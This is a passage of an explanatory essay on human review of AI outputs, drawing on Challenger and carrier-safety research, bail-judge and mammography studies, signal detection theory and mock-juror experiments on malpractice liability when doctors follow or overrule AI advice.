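They had better evidence than they realised. The discussion of temperature had covered only the flights with damaged seals. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four of the coldest launches and on only three of the other twenty. A clinician who suspects that an AI misreads scans from one hospital would have the same problem if she could look up only its known errors. She would also need its correct readings, and those records usually belong to the organisation asking her for proof.

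In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the trouble began years before the call, with the shuttle's second flight in 1981. Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, although the design didn't allow for any erosion. They studied the damage, decided the seal had enough margin to survive it, and carried on flying. When it happened again, they thought they already understood it. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a departure from the original standard because nothing terrible has followed from it.

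She found that the managers had mostly obeyed NASA's rules and that formal reviews had approved the risk at each step, contrary to the popular view that the managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. Her finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on reviews. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next is safe. NASA made a similar mistake in 2003, when debris struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. Weick notes that managers classed the strike as "almost in-family", meaning a kind of event they largely understood. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth.

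A long run of uneventful approvals can have the same effect on a reviewer. Suppose she approves 200 outputs without reading them, 5% are wrong, and she hears about only one wrong approval in ten. She has approved about ten errors but has a 37% chance of hearing about none of them. She may then conclude that skimming is safe and teach it to the next person to join.

A reviewer who approves outputs without reading them has worse evidence than NASA had. NASA recovered the boosters and could examine the damaged seals, but she may never see any harm her approvals cause. If a patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the case looks the same in the reviewer's records as a correct refusal.

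### Accidents that good crews can't prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that organisations could solve these problems through management. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both *interactive complexity*, where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and *tight coupling*, where there is so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

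His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators were free to act, but they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling it needed.

Perrow thought that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control and quick obedience, and he didn't think an organisation could have both. The carriers are a partial answer. Roberts's summary of the early findings in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* describes organisations that follow the hierarchy in routine work but let whoever has the expertise make decisions when things get busy or dangerous.

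Mistakes in many AI reviews are easier to catch or reverse than mistakes in running a reactor. A refusal of treatment can usually wait an hour for a second opinion, and an appeal can reverse it. Perrow's argument applies more strongly where an AI's actions take effect within seconds and trigger others, because permission to object helps little if the harm is done before the reviewer understands what is happening.

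Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the near misses he found fitted Perrow's better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm, which was meant to make the bases safer, also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

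Sagan later argued that extra checkers can also make each of them less careful, and that people may take more risks because they feel protected. In the earlier example of double-checking, a second, independent reviewer cut the number of missed errors from 20 to 8. But if each reviewer is less careful because of the other and catches only 35% of the errors instead of 60%, together they miss 21, one more than a single careful reviewer. The second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37%.

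The carrier crews seem to avoid this, perhaps because a dozen people listen to the same landing and any of them may be standing near the plane. Two clinicians who approve the same file in different offices have less reason to keep each other alert.

### Did the researchers only study the winners?

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common. That can't show which practices matter, since organisations with bad records may have the same ones. Roberts, one of the group's founders, acknowledges that most research in the field still selects its cases this way. She adds that her group studied only parts of each organisation and that "high reliability" has become a marketing label. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that the research also oversimplifies the processes that undermine its advice.

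The carriers have had serious accidents despite their high-reliability label. The Enterprise ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the study, and Rochlin and colleagues suspect that a difficult exercise was partly to blame. *Collisions at Sea & Three Lost Aircraft* (Paradies, 2025) lists what went wrong on one recent deployment of the carrier Harry S. Truman. A cruiser in its own group shot down one of its jets, another fell overboard when the ship turned sharply to avoid a missile, and a third was lost when a badly maintained landing cable failed. The ship also collided with a merchant vessel. Paradies, whose company sells accident-investigation training, asks whether this is still a high-reliability organisation. The ship was under attack, so comparing this deployment with peacetime is unfair, but the losses make it hard to treat the carriers as proof that the practices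 work.

Hospitals offer a better test because many have adopted the five principles deliberately. In 2019, the VA Evidence Synthesis Program, which reviews research for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found seven studies of the effects. In the four most thorough programmes, cases of serious harm from substandard care fell by between 55% and 100%. But none of the studies compared its hospitals with others over the same period, so other changes, such as electronic records, could explain some of the improvement. All four programmes also used the same consulting firm, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

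At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, serious events fell by 67% in four years, but staff surveyed reported no improvement in how the hospital responded to errors, and they thought communication had become less open. At a children's hospital in Indiana, a daily safety meeting improved communication without making people more comfortable about sharing errors. If the Cincinnati programme prevented harm, it apparently did so without making it easier to speak up. Its checklists, training and better investigations may have done more to prevent it. Such programmes are also expensive. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 and its budget for them from $690,000 to $3.3 million.

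The Veterans Affairs health service began a system-wide programme that year. A later study, summarised by PSNet, found that safety culture scores improved over the next two years and that staff reported more events. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that fewer patients came to harm. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), an account of the pilot at one of the service's hospitals, found no consensus on the direct impact of adopting high-reliability principles. The programme has nevertheless reached 170 medical centres, according to *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture*.

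### From the flight deck to the desk

A sailor on a flight deck has reasons to object even without a rule telling him to. He sees within seconds whether a landing went wrong, and the plane might hit him. In the model, letting an error through could harm him so badly that he would stop the landing on a slight suspicion, even if his superiors were unpleasant about it. The clinician who approves a wrongful refusal is in no danger and may never learn what happened to the patient. She has less reason to object, so permission to do so makes less difference to her.

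Carrier crews also train constantly, and Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to a huge school. They think the constant arrival of new people helps, because somebody always has to explain the procedures and somebody else questions them. They warn that stable, routine work without variety leads to complacency. Approving files all day is work of this kind. Weick told Coutu that nuclear plant workers stay alert to failures they almost never see, but that this takes an obsessiveness that can make such places unpleasant to work in. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* also cautions that constant worry is hard to keep up.

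Weick and Sutcliffe believe the principles suit offices too. One of their cases, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019), is Washington Mutual, an American bank that collapsed in 2008. But explaining a failure after the event can't show that a bank which followed the principles would have survived.

Some of the practices used on aircraft carriers don't depend on danger or drills. An employer can promise not to punish mistaken challenges, thank people for correct ones, and stop requiring proof from a reviewer who raises a concern. It can also tell reviewers what happened to the cases they approved, which would give them some of the feedback that sailors get by seeing the results themselves.

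But the sailor can only stop a landing, and if he was wrong, the pilot circles and tries again. A radiologist who overrides an AI, by contrast, replaces its answer with her own, so if the AI was right, the patient now has a wrong diagnosis. The flight deck is therefore a good argument for letting reviewers pause an output and ask for help at little risk to themselves, but a much weaker one for encouraging them to overrule it.

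## The case that approving is usually right

An override helps only if the reviewer's answer is better than the AI's. If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the staff, which is usually why the organisation bought it, a reviewer should approve most of the outputs she wants to change.

Suppose an AI gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a reviewer working alone gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 260. The AI is right in 180 of those cases and the reviewer in 80. If she overrides the AI whenever she disagrees, the final answers are the ones she would have given alone, with 100 more mistakes than if she had approved everything. Even a competent reviewer who has thought hard about a case therefore needs a better reason to override the AI than her own disagreement.

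She can still improve on the AI if she knows which disagreements to trust. Suppose that in 60 of the 260 cases she has seen something the AI couldn't, such as a letter from the patient's doctor, and that she is right in 45 of those 60. If she overrides the AI only in those cases, she corrects 45 errors and adds 15, which raises accuracy to 93%. The case for approving therefore depends on how well reviewers can tell which of their disagreements to trust, as well as on how good the AI is.

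### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But, as Wilson and colleagues noted, they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 where the people were better.

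One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. With the birds, people working with the AI made 10 mistakes per hundred, compared with 19 for people alone and 27 for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

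They also found that showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix human review by showing reviewers more information about the AI.

The experiments had very different results, and many used students or online workers, who had less at stake than a clinician does. They also tested older AI systems. AI has improved a lot since, so people probably now do worse than the AI on more tasks, which strengthens the case for approving. But we can't learn much from the experiments about a reviewer who can open a file the AI never saw.

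### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of these judges in a large American city where an algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges decided 37,855 cases and overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18%. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

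It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so defendants with the same score were similar from one judge to the next, and some judges released nearly all of them. The economists used the differences between judges to estimate how many defendants at each level of risk would have misbehaved if all of them had been released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges wouldn't look worse just for being lenient.

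The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

This is stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments, because it comes from real judges who were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. But they had little opportunity to learn anything new. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearing that followed usually lasted less than five minutes.

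The report did include some facts the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of their other defendants. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (NBER, 2024) shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points.

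A rule that judges must always follow the algorithm would have improved most of their decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. The court couldn't easily exempt them, because they had about as much experience as the others, and most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best.

Angelova and colleagues also cite research in other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires, and most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

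### Letting the AI decide who looks twice

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which an AI first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI cut the radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it.

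Some of the extra cancers a screening method finds might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove the method is better. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

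The trial set out to show that the rate of missed cancers with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, and it succeeded, because the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference between 82 missed cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There is better evidence that AI-supported screening finds a larger share of cancers. It found 80.5%, against 73.8% for the usual procedure, with no increase in false alarms.

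MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms can safely get less human attention if an AI chooses which ones. It doesn't show that radiologists could approve the AI's answers without reading the mammograms, because at least one radiologist read each one. Britain has started testing a similar arrangement in a trial of nearly 700,000 women, and NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says a specialist will still see every scan.

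The MASAI trial also doesn't show that the AI is better than a radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI generally beat radiologists in test-set studies but only matched them on images from ordinary screening. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI found 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6% when both cleared the same share of healthy women. The AI may have helped in MASAI by directing the second radiologist to the right images, even if it was no better at reading them.

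Improving the AI may also help less than expected. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an old and a new version of the same software on past mammograms. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so the upgrade mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

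### The same approval rate, with opposite results

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 20 at random, and since each has a 2% chance of being wrong, she catches 0.4 wrong outputs on average. A third approves everything.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong outputs caught | Sound outputs rejected | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
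| Rejects the 20 wrong outputs | 98% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 98% | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A manager who sees only approval rates can't tell the perfect reviewer from the random one. He might worry most about the third reviewer, who makes about half as many mistakes as the random one. He could make the results worse by ordering everybody to reject at least 2% of outputs. The random reviewer does less damage if her rejections only send the output for a second opinion, because a sound output can then still go through.

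The bail judges show that this problem is real. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for similar defendants.

The table also shows why rubber-stamping is hard to notice when errors are rare. In breast screening, someone who declared every mammogram normal would miss every cancer but still be right more than 99% of the time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate a reviewer's *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her *criterion*, which is how strong her suspicion must be before she objects. An approval rate mixes the two. The criterion corresponds to the challenge threshold in the earlier model. Gaube and colleagues apply this theory to human oversight, where a person gathers evidence about an AI's output until she has enough to justify intervening.

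In the standard version, every output arouses some suspicion, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for wrong and right outputs, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs she challenges) − z(share of right outputs she challenges),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The random reviewer challenges 2% of each, so her d′ is 0. In the invented example below, a well-informed reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a poorly informed one has a d′ of 1. Again, 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong.

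| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs challenged | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, free to object | 14 | 65 | 92% |
| Well informed, under pressure to approve | 6 | 6 | 99% |
| Poorly informed, free to object | 6 | 65 | 93% |
| Poorly informed, told to object more | 14 | 302 | 68% |

The reviewer in the second row has raised her criterion under pressure to approve, so she now objects only when she is at least 29% sure that something is wrong, instead of about 5%. She catches as few errors as the poorly informed reviewer in the third row, but the two reviewers need different help.

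If a manager removes the pressure to approve, the well-informed reviewer catches eight more errors and wrongly challenges 59 more outputs. In the earlier model, a wrong approval did 100 units of harm in total and a mistaken challenge did 6, so the change prevents about 760 units of harm and adds about 360. Encouraging the poorly informed reviewer to object more prevents the same 760 units but adds about 1,420. She needs better records, more training or an easier task before anyone encourages her to object more.

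Doctors also use the word "sensitivity", but they mean the share of cancers that screening finds. A radiologist can raise that share just by calling back more women. MASAI's result is more impressive because screening found more cancers without calling back a larger share of healthy women, which means d′ was also higher.

Two studies of bail suggest that pressure can change a judge's criterion without making her better informed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

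Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the algorithm's predictions hadn't changed, so the judges had no new information about the defendant's risk. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for judges because they can share the blame with the algorithm.

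The two causes aren't always separate. As in the earlier model, a reviewer who won't report errors has less reason to look for them, so pressure then lowers her sensitivity too. Removing the pressure won't help immediately if she no longer knows what a wrong output looks like.

### How to tell deference from a rubber stamp

An organisation could check how often its reviewers' overrides are right. This would have exposed the random reviewer, but it can also penalise people for objecting when they are unsure. In the signal detection example, half of the reviewer's challenges are right while she is under pressure to approve. After her manager removes the pressure, she catches more than twice as many errors, but only about 17% of her challenges are right.

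The organisation also needs to know the right answer, which an override can hide. If a judge detains somebody the algorithm would have released, the court can't find out whether the algorithm was right. Judging overrides only by the cases with known outcomes would therefore mislead the court. Angelova and colleagues needed thousands of cases and nearly random assignment to get around this problem, and few employers have either.

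*Seeded errors* are known mistakes that an organisation places among real cases to measure what a reviewer misses as well as what she catches. But people who make up errors tend to make them too obvious, and a reviewer who suspects a test may read more carefully than usual. The samples are also small. If she catches 12 of 20 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 36% to 81%. Experiments that plant errors have the same problems, though they can test many more people.

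Chouldechova (2022) studied a child-abuse hotline where a glitch had made the software show staff wrong risk scores, and tested whether they overrode the wrong scores more often than the right ones. Nobody had designed these errors, so they couldn't have been unrealistically easy to spot, but an employer can't plan a test around an accidental glitch.

In a *blind second review*, another person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Some breast screening programmes use AI as the extra reader in a similar way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case with a high enough AI score went to a meeting of specialists even if neither radiologist had referred it.

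Blind reviews can mislead because two people with the same training may make the same mistake, and two good experts may disagree. An organisation also has to review many approvals to find a few errors. If a reviewer approves all 1,000 outputs in the example, including the 20 wrong ones, a blind review of 100 has a 12% chance of missing all 20 and making her record look perfect.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since the software usually records it already. A reviewer who approves a forty-page file in three seconds can't have read it, but a longer time doesn't prove that she did, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. The recorded time may also cover the wrong part of the process. The bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, so its length wouldn't show how carefully they had read the report.

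These measures are more informative together. If a reviewer approves 99% of outputs quickly, but catches most seeded errors and agrees with blind second reviews, her employer has good reason to think she is deferring sensibly. If she catches no seeded errors, her approvals may still be mostly right, but her review adds nothing.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer may still make worse ones. An AI that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases does more harm than a reviewer who makes 40 if one of the AI's errors kills somebody and the reviewer's only cause delays. The reviewer might then be right to check for the dangerous kind of error and approve everything else.

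But people may miss the same rare cases. In the Norwegian study, 26 of 1,254 breast cancers got the AI's lowest risk score. Radiologists found only 3 of those 26 at screening, and the other 23 appeared later. To find the 3, they read more than 3,000 mammograms with the lowest score. Someone who thinks 3 cancers are worth that effort can reasonably object to letting the AI clear such images alone, but the radiologists might find more cancers if they spent the time elsewhere.

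An average can also hide a group for whom the AI performs poorly. In MASAI, screening with the AI found 80.5% of cancers overall but only 71.1% of those in women with extremely dense breasts, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Without the AI, screening found 60% of cancers in those women. Their cancers were more likely to be missed than other women's with or without the AI, and removing the AI would have widened the gap. A reviewer helps such a group only if she has information about it that the AI lacks, or if she can send its members for a different test.

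Crootof and colleagues point out that review has purposes besides catching errors. People also want to hear reasons and raise objections, but in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges typically asked defendants no questions. This left defendants little chance to object and judges little chance to learn what the algorithm had missed. The few judges who beat the algorithm apparently did so by using information it lacked, and defendants could often have told them more about their own health and money than the report did.

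## Does liability fall harder on those who disagree with the AI?

Albright argued that a judge who follows a risk score can share the blame for a bad decision with the algorithm. A doctor might hope for the same protection if she follows an AI and the patient sues. A court would ask whether she met the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in her place. In 2019, when there was almost no case law on medical AI, two groups of scholars tried to predict whether courts applying this standard would hold doctors liable for agreeing with an AI or for disagreeing with it.

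Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, thought that following an AI's advice could expose doctors to liability when the advice was unusual. If an AI recommends five times the normal dose of a drug for one patient, a doctor who gives the normal dose instead has met the standard of care, even if the patient gets worse. If she gives the larger dose and it does harm, she has departed from that standard on the AI's advice. They concluded that the safest way to use AI was as a "confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). They saw this as a problem because it gives doctors a reason to ignore an AI whenever its advice adds something new. They also expected the law to change and, according to HealthExec, thought reliance on AI would probably become a defence for unusual treatment well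 before doctors became liable for rejecting its advice.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once an AI diagnoses a disease better than doctors do, using it will become part of the standard of care. A doctor who overrides it will then take "a terrible malpractice risk", even if she has a good reason in that case. If doctors stop overriding it, hospitals will need fewer of them, and fewer people will have the skill to notice its mistakes. The AI's diagnoses will also fill the databases used to train its successors, which could then repeat those mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues wanted the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor, though they admitted this would be expensive.

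### An unusual dose of chemotherapy

Both predictions depend partly on what jurors find reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 on a nationally representative sample of American adults. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning a lower risk of liability.

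| The AI recommended | The doctor | Dose the patient received | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard | 5.09 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard | 3.87 |

A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if she had overruled the AI to give it, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the non-standard dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the non-standard one raised the score by only 0.68 points, whether doctors followed the AI or overruled it. In this experiment, following the AI's recommendation protected the doctor nearly twice as much as giving the standard dose.

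Price and colleagues were right that a doctor is safest from liability when the AI confirms the standard treatment and she follows it. But in the experiment, when the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting its advice didn't make her safer, and participants slightly preferred the doctor who accepted it. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), Gerke, one of Price's colleagues, still called AI safest as a confirmatory tool. She added, citing this experiment, that using AI might be closer to the standard of care than people think.

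Tobia and colleagues found that 77% of participants gave at least middling importance to both the AI's advice and standard treatment. The ratings also didn't split into two clusters, so the averages didn't seem to hide one group that cared only about the AI's advice and another that cared only about standard treatment. Participants also thought that most doctors would have made the decisions they rated as reasonable. The researchers therefore predicted that doctors would have even more reason to accept AI advice as its use became common.

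In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023. They also ran it in Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of a jury. There, they asked 248 doctors to imagine themselves as the expert in the case and compared them with 1,358 members of the public.

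| The AI's advice and the doctor's response | American public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | about 6 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans ranked the four doctors in the same order as before, but agreeing with the AI now added only 0.42 points, down from 1.22. They may not have become more sceptical of AI, because the effect of giving the standard dose also fell, from 0.68 to 0.29, and the researchers had changed the wording of the question. Still, the prediction that accepting AI advice would become a stronger defence hadn't come true by 2023.

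The German doctors were more lenient overall, but they too thought less of a colleague who rejected standard advice from the AI than of one who accepted it. They know how doctors make decisions, so jurors' ignorance can't explain this. They were also willing to excuse a doctor who gave a non-standard dose on the AI's advice. All of them worked at university hospitals, though, and court-appointed experts may have more specialised knowledge and more experience of lawsuits.

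Whether the doctor accepted or rejected non-standard advice made no significant difference in any of the three groups. Even the lowest rating in the later experiment was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant thought a reasonable doctor could have rejected the standard advice. The ratings therefore show which doctors face a greater risk of liability, but not that any of them would lose in court.

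### A missed brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at the university, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public for something closer to a verdict on invented lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Only the information about the AI changed between versions of the case.

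| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the radiologist had no AI | 56.3% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often it misses things | 34.0% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, and how often it is wrong | 48.8% |

The radiologist was held liable about 17 percentage points more often after disagreeing with a correct AI than when there was no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the rate was only about 6 points lower than with no AI. A hospital that buys such a system therefore makes some of its radiologists' mistakes slightly easier to defend and others much harder.

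Bernstein suspects that people think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a similar public assumption. But a juror could have a better reason for blaming this radiologist. The AI's flag was a warning, and a radiologist who misses a bleed after being warned has less of an excuse than one who wasn't warned. How much less depends on how reliable the warning was, so it makes sense that the error rate changed people's minds.

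In the other invented lawsuit, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment for cancer, and the patient died. The results were weaker for this case, so the brain-bleed figures may overstate the effect in other kinds of cases.

The same researchers then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in March 2026, which used the brain-bleed case with 282 new participants. The case had two versions, and the AI correctly flagged the scan in both. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the flag, and missed the bleed both times.

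In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 people told of a single reading (nearly 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 told of two readings (53%). The latter figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment who blamed a radiologist with no AI, so the additional reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

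The experiment doesn't show why. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for making more effort, or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence it. The researchers could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who reads the scan twice after seeing the flag. The answer would affect what hospitals should do, because rereading only the flagged scans would take much less time than reading every scan first without the AI, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

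Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each radiology practice would have to weigh the extra time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk. A practice could also get the legal benefit without much checking. Participants heard that the radiologist had read the scan twice, which a hurried radiologist could truthfully say after two glances. The Australian nurses who checked each other's drug doses show how easily a second check becomes a formality.

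### Flagged scans and cleared scans

"If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," says Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, in Penn State's account. But the consequences of being wrong are very different depending on whether a radiologist dismisses a scan that the AI flagged or investigates one that it cleared.

| | If the patient is ill | If the patient is healthy |
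|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan, radiologist dismisses it | Missed illness; 73% of mock jurors blame her | Right decision |
| AI flags the scan, radiologist orders tests | Right decision | Needless tests |
| AI clears the scan, radiologist agrees | Missed illness; 50% of mock jurors blame her | Right decision |
| AI clears the scan, radiologist orders tests | Right decision | Needless tests |

Needless tests cost money and frighten people, and some carry medical risks, but they rarely seem to lead to lawsuits. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a British review in which most claims against radiologists alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. This is only indirect evidence, because a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy may have a good complaint but find no lawyer willing to take it.

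The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how this affects a radiologist. Suppose that without an AI, fear of a lawsuit leads her to order more tests whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is at least 2%. If jurors become more likely to blame her for a miss, this threshold should fall in proportion. Based on the mock jurors' responses, it would fall to about 1.5% for a scan the AI flagged (2% × 56.3 / 72.9) and rise to about 2.3% for one it cleared.

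To dismiss a flag, the reviewer would have to be 98.5% sure that the AI was wrong, but a 2.3% suspicion would be enough to challenge an all-clear. Liability therefore makes it very hard to disagree with the AI's flags and very easy to disagree with its all-clears. The law favours testing, so it favours approving the AI's output only when the AI recommends a test.

Most of this pressure doesn't come from AI. The radiologist already ordered tests once she thought the chance of illness was 2%, because patients sue over missed illnesses and not over needless tests. The flag changed that threshold by only half a percentage point. If jurors always learned the error rates, the threshold would be about 2.3% for a flagged scan and 3.3% for a cleared one, so she would still be cautious.

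Small changes in the threshold can still affect many people. Suppose the AI has flagged the scans of 50 patients, and the radiologist thinks each has a 1.8% chance of a bleed. At a threshold of 2%, she would send them all home. At 1.5%, she would order further tests for all 50 and find about one bleed. The tests could well be worthwhile, since an untreated bleed can kill. They would be harder to justify for a slow-growing tumour that might never have caused trouble, but her legal reasons for ordering them would be much the same.

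The calculation also leaves out that a flag probably makes a patient more likely to sue if the hospital keeps it. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, reports that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could find a dismissed flag years later. The article also cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

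Reviewers who disagree with an AI have some reason to fear liability. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* reported a verdict against an Oregon radiologist who had missed a suspicious mass on a woman's annual screening scans two years in a row. The woman later died. The report doesn't mention any AI, but if one had flagged the mass in either year, a stored record of the flag would have given the family's lawyers further evidence.

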